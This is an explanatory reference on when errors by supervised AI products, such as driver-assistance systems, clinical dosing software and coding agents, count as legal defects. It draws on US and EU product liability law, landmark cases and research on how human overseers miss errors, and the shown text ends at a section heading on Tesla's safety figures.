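# When an AI product's error counts as a defect if a human is supposed to catch it

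## Products sold as supervised and three tests for their errors

Many AI products come with the condition that a person watches them and corrects their mistakes. Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate a car while a driver stays at the wheel. Clinical decision support software suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians, who make the decision. Coding agents write and run software on a developer's computer, and often stop for approval before doing anything risky. In each case the maker, the company that designs and supplies the product, relies on an overseer to catch its errors.

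When the overseer misses an error and someone is injured, the injured person may blame the product, and the maker can respond that its instructions called for supervision. Whether the error counts as a defect often determines who pays, and can determine whether the maker has to recall the product. The answer depends largely on how far a court or regulator may rely on the overseer to catch errors when judging the product's safety.

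### What makers tell the overseer

In the first of three invented incidents, a car with driver assistance switched on approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. The system does not detect the sign, and the car drives on. The driver, who has made the same trip for months without trouble, is looking at a shop window and brakes too late to avoid hitting a cyclist.

In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road at all times and be ready to act immediately. It warns that in rare cases the system may not stop for a stop sign or traffic light, and it leaves the decision whether to stop to the driver: "You are driving Model S at all times." The car flashes and chimes when it does not detect the driver's hands, and a driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings loses the feature for a week. UNECE's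 *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, also leaves responsibility with the driver, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for traffic rules that the system cannot fully follow.

A hospital doctor consults a dosing program about a drug with a standard dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The patient's record gives a weight of 154, in pounds. The program reads the number as kilograms and recommends 2,310 milligrams, when the right dose is about 1,050. The doctor is busy and accepts the recommendation.

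Here the doctor's review affects how the law classifies the software. Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, on four conditions. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one condition is that the maker intends clinicians to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A doctor who did so would check the inputs, see a weight of 154 kilograms, and stop. The FDA does not extend the exclusion to software for urgent, time-sensitive decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

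In the last incident, a developer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent finds two databases with similar names, proposes a command that would delete the one with live customer records, and waits for permission. The developer, who has already approved forty commands that morning, approves this one.

Anthropic's *How we approach security* says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. OpenAI's agent, Codex, sends approval requests to the user by default and requires approval whenever a connected tool labels an action as destructive. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also advises developers to treat the agent's suggestions like any other pull request, the usual way programmers submit changes for colleagues to check. Both companies offer a setting in which a second AI model reviews actions in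 the user's place, and those actions may have no human overseer.

The driver has the least time to catch an error, because the car acts unless somebody stops it, whereas the overdose and the deletion need somebody's consent. Codex is a partial exception, since in its usual setting it edits files in the developer's working folder without asking, so some of its errors are already in the files when the developer first looks.

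### Error, defect, harm and fault

An *error* is an output or action of the product that is wrong for the situation. Driving through the stop sign is an error even if nobody is nearby. *Harm* is any injury or loss that results. *Fault* is a failure of care by a person or company, such as the driver's glance at the shop window or a maker's decision to skip a round of testing. A *defect* is a shortcoming that makes the product less safe than the law requires, and each legal regime sets its own requirement.

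Any of these can occur without the others. In a crash described in a torts text on Open Casebook, a library of free law teaching materials, Thomas Jenner hit a bicycle shop in a car that nobody had reason to think was malfunctioning, so there was harm without a defect. A malfunction can also occur without proof of a defect, as in a Texas case about a Ford pickup truck, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of another free casebook. Tiburicio Ledesma's truck, with about 4,100 miles on it, hit two parked cars and came to rest with its rear axle detached. Ledesma argued that the axle had come loose and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had torn it loose. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but in 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the truck departed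 from Ford's specifications. The court added that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect in Texas. The claimant has to identify the specific defect and rule out other causes.

On that reasoning, the cyclist could not win just by proving that the car ran the stop sign. European law is more favorable to claimants on this point. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, though the maker may rebut the presumption. It is unclear whether a missed stop sign is an "obvious malfunction" when the manual warns that the system will sometimes miss one.

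Compensation is the best-known consequence of calling a product defective. The European Union directive, which covers software as well as physical goods, entitles people to compensation for certain listed kinds of damage caused by a defective product placed on the market after 8 December 2026. These include injury to the cyclist or the patient but not the loss of the customer database, because the directive covers data only if nobody uses them for professional purposes.

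In the United States, a defect can also lead to a recall. The U.S. Code requires a carmaker that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it relates to safety, to notify the government and the vehicles' owners. The carmaker must then fix the problem under the section headed *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*. These duties can apply before anyone has had an accident, because Title 49 of the Code defines "motor vehicle safety" as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk".

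The authority that permits a product's sale checks it against a list of requirements and need not use the word "defect". UNECE's rules require the authority to approve a vehicle type that meets them. Approval does not settle liability, so a maker can lawfully sell a car and still lose a lawsuit over its design. Under the U.S. Code's vehicle safety provisions, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a maker from liability at common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case.

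### Kinds of defect, and strict liability

American courts generally sort defects into three kinds. The sorting comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998), a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars which many courts follow. All three could occur in the car that missed the stop sign:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. One car leaves the factory with its front camera mounted crooked.
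- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every car of the model checks only for hands on the steering wheel, say, when the maker could also have fitted a camera that follows the driver's eyes.
- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Perhaps the manual nowhere mentions that the system can miss stop signs.

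Most disputes over AI errors are likely to be about design. Copies of a program are normally identical. The dosing program that mistook pounds for kilograms did what any other copy would have done with the same record, so its error is hard to call a departure from the design.

Product liability is often *strict*, which means that it depends on the condition of the product. The injured person does not have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, as they would in an ordinary negligence claim. The older American rule, section 402A of the previous Restatement, makes a seller liable for an unreasonably dangerous defective product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care" (as reprinted by CALI). The seller of the crooked camera therefore cannot defend a claim by showing that the camera was made by a company with an excellent inspection department.

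Strict liability for design and warning defects is less strict than its name suggests. The definitions depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so the two sides argue about what a sensible maker would have done, much as they would in a negligence case. Courts also disagree about whether the claimant must always produce a reasonable alternative design. An error alone does not establish strict liability, because the claimant must still prove a defect, harm, and a causal link between them.

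### Three ways to treat the overseer

None of these definitions specifies what to assume about the overseer. The foreseeable risk could be the risk with a perfect driver, an ordinary driver or no driver. Each of the three tests below uses one of these assumptions. The tests' names are this reference's own, and no court or statute uses them.

Under the **output test**, a judge looks only at the product's errors and ignores the overseer. The car drove through a stop sign where a safe car would have stopped, so it is defective. The driver's glance at the shop window may affect how the parties divide the damages, but not whether the car is defective. This test is easy to apply and gives makers a strong reason to reduce errors. It would also make nearly every assistance product on the market defective, including ones that make people safer. Such products can be wrong fairly often and still be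 worth having. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites clinical studies in which diagnostic error rates fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians worked with AI decision support.

Under the **attentive-overseer test**, a judge assumes an overseer who always does what the instructions require. The car is defective only if it would have been dangerous even with that driver at the wheel, which can depend on half a second of reaction time. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, and the system normally begins to brake 30 metres before the line. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake cannot know that anything is wrong until the 30-metre mark. If this driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 20 metres and then needs 13 more to brake hard, so it stops 3 metres past the line. With a reaction time of one second, it would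 stop nearly 4 metres short.

On these figures, the slower driver can stop in time only by deciding to brake before the system would normally have started braking. Tesla requires this, telling drivers never to try to predict whether the car will stop and to judge each intersection for themselves. A driver who followed these instructions would have stopped, so the car passes the attentive-overseer test. But because the manufacturer writes the instructions, it could pass the test with a worse car and stricter instructions, without making the cyclist any safer.

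Under the **actual-overseer test**, a judge considers the product together with how its overseers can be expected to behave. Here, that means a driver who has used the system for months, has seen it stop at hundreds of signs, and sometimes looks away. The cyclist's lawyer would ask how often the system misses signs, how often real drivers brake in time, and what the maker could have done to keep drivers watching the road. One missed sign does not decide the case, because the car may well be safe enough if drivers nearly always recover. If many do not, and a workable design change would have helped, the car looks defective even though the manual forbade what the driver did. This test comes closest to measuring danger on the street, but it needs data that the maker often has and the injured person does not. It also holds makers responsible for some of their customers' carelessness, which makers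 will say is unfair.

### Residual risk

The difference between the tests can be put into numbers. The harm that remains after the overseer has acted is the *residual risk*, and it is roughly

residual risk = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

where the error rate counts dangerous errors, those that will do harm unless someone steps in, and the catch rate is the share of them that the overseer notices and corrects in time.

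Suppose a machine makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and its overseer catches 99% of these errors, which leaves one harmful miss per 100,000 hours. The maker then improves the machine to one dangerous error per 10,000 hours. The overseer, who now almost never sees an error, pays less attention and catches only 80%. That leaves one harmful miss per 50,000 hours, twice the original rate, even though the machine is ten times more reliable.

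| | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Catch rate | 99% | 80% |
| Harmful misses | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per 50,000 hours |

The figures are invented, but the concern is old, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) is one of several works to point out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Better machines are not necessarily more dangerous overall. In this example, the improved machine would let through as many errors as the original if the overseer caught 90% of them, and fewer if the overseer caught more. In general, a tenfold cut in errors means fewer get past the overseer as long as the share the overseer misses grows less than tenfold.

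A judge using the output test would prefer the improved machine, which makes a tenth as many errors as the original. Under the attentive-overseer test, the two machines would rank equally if a diligent overseer would catch every error either one made. The original ranks as safer only under the actual-overseer test.

The formula needs an accurate catch rate. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* includes a table in which a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 60% of the time, and both fail together in 8% of cases. That figure is 20% times 40%, which is correct only if the person and the AI err independently. But a faded stop sign that is hard for the camera to see may also be hard for the driver to see. The catch rate must therefore come from errors the product actually makes, because a rate from drills with obvious mistakes will make the product look safer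 than it is.

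## Design defects, foreseeable inattention and the limits of warnings

American courts have two main tests for a defective design. One is based on what ordinary consumers expect of the product, and the other on whether the maker failed to use a safer design that was available at a reasonable cost. The judges who developed these tests were mostly thinking of presses, tractors and tires, but under either test a case can depend on how attentive the user was likely to be.

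### Consumer expectations

The *consumer expectations test* comes from a comment on section 402A of the older Restatement. Kansas applies the test, and Justice Davis (2000) quotes the comment in *Delaney v. Deere and Co*: a product is unreasonably dangerous only if the danger goes "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer who purchases it".

With driver assistance, the ordinary consumer is usually also the person supervising the system, so a jury has to decide what drivers believe about it. The manual's warning about stop signs may lower their expectations, and months of uneventful trips may raise them again. The cyclist didn't buy the system or read its manual, and probably had no expectations about it.

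Consumer expectations are also a poor guide to technical questions, since few drivers have a view on how often a camera should recognize a faded sign. In *Soule v. General Motors*, a car-crash case in Open Casebook's *Class 9*, California's Supreme Court held that jurors may not use the consumer expectations test when users cannot know from common experience how safely the product should have performed. In such cases, jurors must weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Kansas has kept the test but lets both sides offer evidence about the likelihood of harm and the feasibility of a safer design, so a trial there may be much like a trial elsewhere.

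### Risk-utility and the reasonable alternative design

Most states use some form of the *risk-utility test*. The Third Restatement's definition of a design defect, which is based on a reasonable alternative design, is one version. Judge Cooke (1976), in *Micallef v. Miehle Co*, described the underlying idea as balancing the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of the precaution that would avoid it. A claimant might show that competitors fitted the missing safety device, or that a cotter pin costing a penny would have prevented the accident. The maker might reply that the device would make the product unworkable or too expensive to sell.

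Under a comment to the Third Restatement, reprinted in the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), juries may also consider the product's warnings, its maintenance and appearance, and the expectations created by its marketing. The alternative design must also be safer overall, so a design that would have protected the claimant is not enough if it would have created equal or greater dangers for other people. Under a Texas statute, the claimant must prove a design defect by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the defect is more likely than not to exist.

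The overseer's behaviour matters under this test to the extent that the maker could have foreseen it. A maker has to account for *foreseeable misuse*, which is use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have expected. Cooke held that a maker's duty of care extends to unintended but reasonably foreseeable uses, and a recital in the European Union's directive mentions users' lack of concentration. The Restatement, however, does not require makers to foresee every conceivable abuse. A maker can easily foresee that a driver will glance at a shop window. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hand sensor and then falls asleep is a harder case, although a maker that has seen such weights for sale online can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen their use.

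### A driver monitor in figures

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 cars with driver assistance. Over their lifetime the cars will make 1,000 dangerous errors. Drivers will catch 99% of them, so ten will end in crashes, which cost $2 million each. The maker could have spent $40 a car, or $4 million in total, on a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and sounds an alarm when they wander. Drivers would then have caught 99.6% of the errors, and four would have ended in crashes instead of ten. The camera would have prevented $12 million in crash costs for $4 million, so leaving it out looks like a design defect.

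A judge applying the attentive-overseer test would assume that every driver always watches the road and brakes in time. The monitor would then have no crashes to prevent, so a sensible maker would not spend $4 million on it. This assumption reverses the verdict, although the car and the monitor have not changed.

The driver-monitoring camera also does not improve the car's result under the output test, because it does not help the car detect stop signs. The car makes 1,000 errors with or without it. A claimant under that test would have to propose a better sign detector.

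| Test | What the judge counts | Without monitor | With monitor | Saving from a $4 million monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Dangerous errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Attentive overseer | Crashes with perfect drivers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Actual overseer | Crashes with real drivers | 10 | 4 | $12 million |

The monitor would pay for itself by preventing just two crashes, so the claimant does not need precise figures. The maker can still dispute the estimate that it would prevent six. Drivers might learn to ignore the alarm, or it might startle some of them into crashing. If it caused four new crashes, the net saving would be two crashes, which only equals the monitor's cost, and a claimant who has to prove that the benefits exceed the cost would lose.

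The maker could also point to its warnings. Suppose a blunt dashboard message, which costs almost nothing, had already cut crashes from ten to one. The monitor could then save at most $2 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. If the message had only cut crashes from ten to nine, the monitor could still prevent up to nine. On this arithmetic, a warning to keep watching can make up for a missing safety device only if enough people follow it.

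### Machines without guards

Courts faced much the same question in cases about factory and farm machinery. New York's rule that an obvious danger excuses the maker came from one of these cases. In *Campo v. Scofield*, Judge Fuld (1950) described a man who was feeding onions into an onion-topping machine on his son's farm when its revolving steel rollers caught his hands. He sued because the machine had no guard or stopping device. The court held that the maker's duty was to keep the machine free of hidden dangers, and the rollers were in plain sight.

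New Jersey's Supreme Court was less forgiving in 1972. John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high-school student, worked nights at a factory, and one evening his foreman put him on a ten-ton punch press he had never used. In each cycle of about ten seconds, Bexiga placed a metal disc on the die by hand and pressed a foot pedal, which brought down the ram to punch two holes in the disc. After about 270 cycles, he noticed a disc out of place and reached back to straighten it just as his foot went to the pedal. The ram crushed his hand, and he lost fingers.

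An engineer testified that a simple device would probably have prevented the accident. It had two buttons spaced so that the operator had to use both hands to start the press, keeping them well away from the die. Manufacturers already fitted it to large presses. For small presses, they customarily left safety devices to the factory that bought the press, and a state statute also required the factory to provide them. According to the engineer, buyers "almost never" did.

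The lower courts thought the maker could rely on the buyer to install a safety device. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp*, Justice Proctor (1972) refused to leave so critical a matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury could find the press defective. It also barred the maker from blaming Bexiga for having his hand under the ram, since the missing device would have guarded against that accident.

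A company that sells driver assistance without a driver monitor similarly relies on its customers to supply the missing safety component, their own attention. The comparison is imperfect because the two buttons keep the operator's hands away from the ram when the press starts, while an eye-tracking camera only makes a distracted driver more likely to look up. A closer equivalent would be a system that slows the car to a stop when the driver does not respond.

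New York abandoned the *Campo* rule in 1976, in a case about a printing press. Its operator, Paul Micallef, noticed that a speck of foreign matter was spoiling the pages. Printers removed such specks by holding a piece of plastic lightly against the spinning plate, because the press needed at least three hours to resume printing after a stop. Micallef knew the danger, and his foreman told him to be careful. The press drew in the plastic and his hand. The manufacturer's engineers had watched printers remove specks this way. An expert testified that at least three types of guard were available, two of them for over 30 years, and that none would have interfered with the work.

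Cooke criticized the old rule for protecting a maker whenever a danger was plain to see, even if the injured person had not seen it. Under the new rule, a jury could still consider how obvious the danger was when judging the worker's own care, but obviousness alone would no longer defeat the claim. The opinion's treatment of foreseeable use is a problem for today's makers, because a carmaker that collects data from its customers' cars knows far more about their habits than the press manufacturer in Micallef knew about printers' habits, and will have trouble arguing that those habits were unforeseeable.

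Cooke also wanted responsibility to fall on whoever was in the best position to eliminate the danger. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) finds similar reasoning behind the growth of product liability from the automobile to e-commerce, and argues that product liability law can handle AI too. Lawyers call the party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". It is not obvious who that is here. A driver can easily watch the road for the next two seconds, but watching it for two hours while the car does nearly all the work is much harder, and a $40 camera may be the cheaper way to make sure it happens.

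The Massachusetts case of Leslie Uloth deals most directly with momentary inattention. Uloth, a laborer for the town of Amesbury, volunteered in 1970 to fill in for a sick colleague on a garbage truck. About ten minutes into the job, he pulled the lever that started the packing blade, then lit a cigarette. He heard the engine get louder, assumed the truck was about to leave, and jumped for the rear step. He lost his balance, and the descending blade severed his left foot. The jury found the makers negligent in their design but not in their warnings, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict.

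Justice Abrams (1978), in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, explained that a warning does not prevent injuries from "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness", which safety devices are partly meant to guard against. A worker may also have no real choice but to use a dangerous machine or leave the job. Where a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer cannot avoid liability simply by warning of the risk. The claimant must still show that a modification was available and would have reduced the risk without undue cost or interference with the machine's work.

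### Can "keep watching" cure an unsafe design?

Comment j to section 402A strongly supported makers who relied on warnings. It allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it, and provided that a product with such a warning, "which is safe for use if it is followed", was not defective. This is very nearly the attentive-overseer test, which the car that missed the stop sign would pass.

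The Texas Supreme Court refused to follow comment j in a case about an exploding tire. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, which he thought was 16 inches because it had just held a 16-inch tire. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned against combining the two sizes and against leaning over the tire during inflation. Martinez leaned over the tire while inflating it, and it exploded.

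He argued that Goodrich, the tire's maker, should have used a stronger steel wire in the bead, the part of the tire that grips the wheel. He did not object to the label. Goodrich's expert testified that on a mismatched wheel, the existing wire might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the stronger wire might not break until 130. Competitors had adopted the stronger wire by the early 1980s, years before Goodrich made this tire. The court upheld the judgment against Goodrich by five votes to four.

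The majority followed comment l of the Third Restatement, whose drafters had rejected comment j as "unfortunate language". Under comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning will normally be enough. The drafters observed that a warning may never reach some users, and that others may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it. At trial, one of Goodrich's engineers had agreed that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but always encounter the design.

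The drafters drew on Howard Latin's article *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), which used the work of cognitive theorists to argue that a warning should supplement a reasonably safe design, not substitute for one. As the title suggests, the argument applies to well-written warnings too.

The accident in Davis's Kansas case illustrates one such limit. Gene Delaney bought a tractor loader in 1979. He read and understood its warning not to lift round hay bales without a special clamp, though he had no bales to lift at the time. When he took up farming again in 1990, he did not remember rereading the warning. He was carrying a bale on homemade forks when it fell and crushed him. Better wording would have done little to help him remember the warning after eleven years.

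Kansas also rejected comment j, while keeping the consumer expectations test and declining to adopt comment l, which would have required a reasonable alternative design. A state can therefore refuse to let a warning excuse a bad design under either test.

Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that a warning costs so little that leaving one out can easily look negligent, but that too many warnings confuse users or dull their attention. The Third Restatement's two reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, later proposed that anyone who challenges a warning should have to produce a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Someone injured by a supervised car would struggle to propose a better warning than "keep your eyes on the road", so a claim is likelier to succeed if it challenges the car's design.

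"Keep watching" is also a more demanding instruction than the one on Martinez's tire. A mechanic can follow the tire's warning by standing back for a minute or so, but a driver has to keep watching throughout every journey and nearly always finds that it made no difference.

### The maker's side

Four of the nine Texas judges would have ruled for Goodrich. Justice Hecht, who wrote for them, did not defend comment j and accepted that people often disregard instructions. He objected that the majority had gone to the opposite extreme, and that a maker would now be liable whenever a feasible change could have made the product safer, even if the warning had already dealt with nearly all the risk. He thought the right comparison was between the redesigned tire and the existing tire together with its label.

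The evidence on this point favored Goodrich. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from mounting a labeled tire on the wrong wheel, although makers had produced thousands of labeled tires and more than thirty million 16.5-inch wheels. The stronger wire would have made an explosion less likely but still possible, whereas anyone who followed the label was safe. The majority thought this evidence might persuade many juries, but left it to them to weigh. However, thousands of tires is not a very large number, and nobody can calculate a catch rate from one claim without knowing how often mechanics tried to mount a labeled tire on the wrong wheel.

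Hecht also distinguished a slip from a decision. A sign cannot help a garbage collector who loses his balance, but a man who knows he shouldn't lean over a tire can choose not to. If makers have to pay for deliberate carelessness, they will raise their prices, and careful customers will subsidize careless ones. A driver who reads messages for a mile is closer to the man with the tire. An intermediate case can arise after months of uneventful driving, when a driver gradually stops checking without ever deciding to disregard the manual. The subsidy argument is also weaker when the injured person is a cyclist, who did not buy the car and was not careless.

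Even judges who expanded makers' duties accepted limits. Cooke wrote that a maker is not an insurer and does not have to supply accident-proof goods. In a case that Hecht quoted, about a household cleaner containing hydrofluoric acid, a California court made a related point about warnings. It said that a law requiring juries to ignore a product's instructions would make a power saw seem absurdly dangerous and would drive many useful products off the market. The same could happen to a good dosing program if a jury had to imagine a hospital where nobody checks the doses.

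Makers have little duty to warn of dangers that everyone knows about. According to Davis, most states that have considered the question agree that makers need not warn customers that knives cut or that driving fast is dangerous. With driver assistance, the driver needs to know that the camera has missed a stop sign, though the maker might argue that the sign is obvious because the driver can see it as well as the camera can. Unlike the rollers of an onion-topping machine, which are always in view, that failure becomes visible only when the car does not slow down, and that may be too late.

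Another argument is that people who have agreed to supervise a product expect less of it. On this view, someone who buys a car with a manual full of cautions cannot expect it to drive unsupervised. The argument is fair if only the manual shaped the buyer's expectations. It weakens if the maker's advertisements showed drivers relaxing, since juries may consider how the maker portrayed the product. A finding of defect also does not clear the user of all blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury divided responsibility between a driver and Tesla.

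### Defect as malfunction

Under the risk-utility test, the cyclist's lawyer has to show that a monitor was feasible, what it would have cost and roughly how many crashes it would have prevented. Recent scholarship on AI liability proposes defining a defect as a malfunction instead. On this reading, section 402A grew out of warranty law, and a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect, however carefully the maker designed it. The lawyer could then start with the missed stop sign, without first finding a flaw in the software or designing a replacement.

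This is the strongest form of the output test because it rests on what the maker sold. Buyers pay for a car that stops at stop signs, and this one did not stop. The Third Restatement contains a narrower version of the idea, which requires no alternative design when a product plainly defeats its own purpose.

Under the Third Restatement, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. This test works well enough for an airbag, because the maker specifies the physical conditions that should set it off. If a crash does not meet those conditions and the airbag stays folded, it has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. Engineers give AI safety software much broader goals, such as "do not crash". With that goal, every crash is a malfunction, and the maker is liable unless the software is perfect.

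Such a rule would penalize makers for trying to improve safety. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without automatic emergency braking and 10 with it. At $2 million a crash, the feature saves $180 million. The maker would owe $20 million for the remaining 10 crashes, while a competitor that never fitted the feature would owe nothing for its 100. Abrams raised an early form of this objection in 1978, when Uloth's opponents argued that a machine that functions as intended cannot be negligently designed. Their rule would have excused a needlessly dangerous machine that worked as planned and punished a designer whose safety feature failed.

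The scholarly reply is to measure a product's performance against consumers' expectations, not the maker's intentions. Consumers who have received an adequate warning about a risk do not expect the maker to have eliminated it. An occasional missed stop sign would then not be a malfunction, and makers would not have to build perfect products.

The reply works, but it makes warnings relevant again. If a sentence in the manual can lower what drivers expect, a maker can use it to avoid liability for a malfunction, much as comment j once let makers use warnings to avoid liability for a design defect. A court could limit this by asking what drivers reasonably understood the warning to mean. The warning in Tesla's manual, for instance, covers only "rare cases". If drivers take that to mean one sign in 100,000, and the car misses one in 1,000, it misses signs a hundred times as often as they expect,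 and the warning should not protect the maker.

Suppose instead that the maker publishes the true rate and buyers understand it. The car then performs as they expect, so the malfunction claim fails even if it hits many cyclists. The cyclist's lawyer would have to return to the risk-utility test, where they could use the published rate as evidence that the maker should have fitted a monitor.

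## How often human overseers catch errors

The calculation for the driver monitor assumed that drivers catch 99% of the car's errors. Measured catch rates are scarce, because makers seldom learn about the errors their customers missed unless somebody got hurt. In a laboratory, researchers can plant errors and measure how often people notice them. They can't safely make a car miss a stop sign on a public road, so studies of drivers mostly record what drivers do with their eyes and hands, and how often they crash.

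### Why overseers miss errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a well-motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The improved machine in the residual-risk example had this problem.

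Taking over is also slow, because the operator first has to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver may have only a second or two to take over.

Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be an expert at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found signs of this at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI polyp detector. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the detector was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

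Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, over other evidence. It causes errors of omission, when the overseer does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when the overseer acts on wrong advice. The driver who expects the car to stop at the sign makes the first kind of error, and the doctor who accepts 2,310 milligrams makes the second. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on this bias and on complacency, which sets in when other tasks compete for the overseer's attention. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is a problem for a maker whose main safeguard is an instruction.

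### What drivers do while the car drives

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has lent people cars with driver assistance (IIHS calls it "partial automation") for a month at a time and recorded how they behaved. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) covers two such studies, both with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

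In one study, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo whose system required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups. The first two groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of the same Volvo system, in which the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over a month of use. The driver who ran the stop sign had used the system for more than a month.

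The other study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation for a month as they used a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. About half of the warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

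Drivers usually responded to a warning within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. In 72 cases they responded too slowly and the alarms escalated. In 16 of those, the driver ignored every alarm and lost the feature for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing the feature evidently didn't deter that person.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalations fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. Drivers responded quickly to the reminders, yet in the seconds around each one they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more than before. A maker could present the drop in escalations as proof that its reminders work, but drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. A monitor that tracks the eyes is harder to get around this way, but a court assessing one would still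 want to see how drivers behave after a few weeks with it.

Reminders are also slow compared with the errors they guard against. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* calls for a visual and audible alert, or a similar pair, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 310 metres in that time. The best systems react sooner, and in one test a Lexus began its alerts after four seconds. Such alerts can cut short a long lapse, but they do little about a two-second glance away from the road. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), a glance of that length is enough to double the risk of a crash or near-crash.

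An average catch rate can also hide a dangerous minority of drivers. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, a 2026 driving-simulator study, observes that people differ greatly in how well they sustain the attention needed to take over promptly. If a system's average driver catches 99% of errors, some may catch far fewer, and those drivers will cause most of the crashes.

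### Crash records

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes in Nissan and BMW cars, a benefit that would have made the added distraction matter less. Insurance claims were lower for cars with automatic emergency braking, but partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction.

Police records from 17 states do not clearly show that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes per vehicle than Rogues without crash avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT had 62% fewer. But Jessica Cicchino, who did the analysis, found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers seldom have much reason to switch ProPILOT on. The gap was widest after dark, and the Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good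 headlights, so the headlights may explain some of the apparent benefit.

These data do not show whether the system was on when the car crashed, and the cars were between five and eleven years old. But in June 2026, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute still saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. The records also do not show that partial automation causes more crashes. Drivers may be catching enough of its errors to leave the crash rate unchanged, or they may use it too little for any effect to appear.

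Crash reports are also a poor record of what the driver was doing. IIHS compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while the police had recorded phone use in less than 1%.

### Tesla's safety figures

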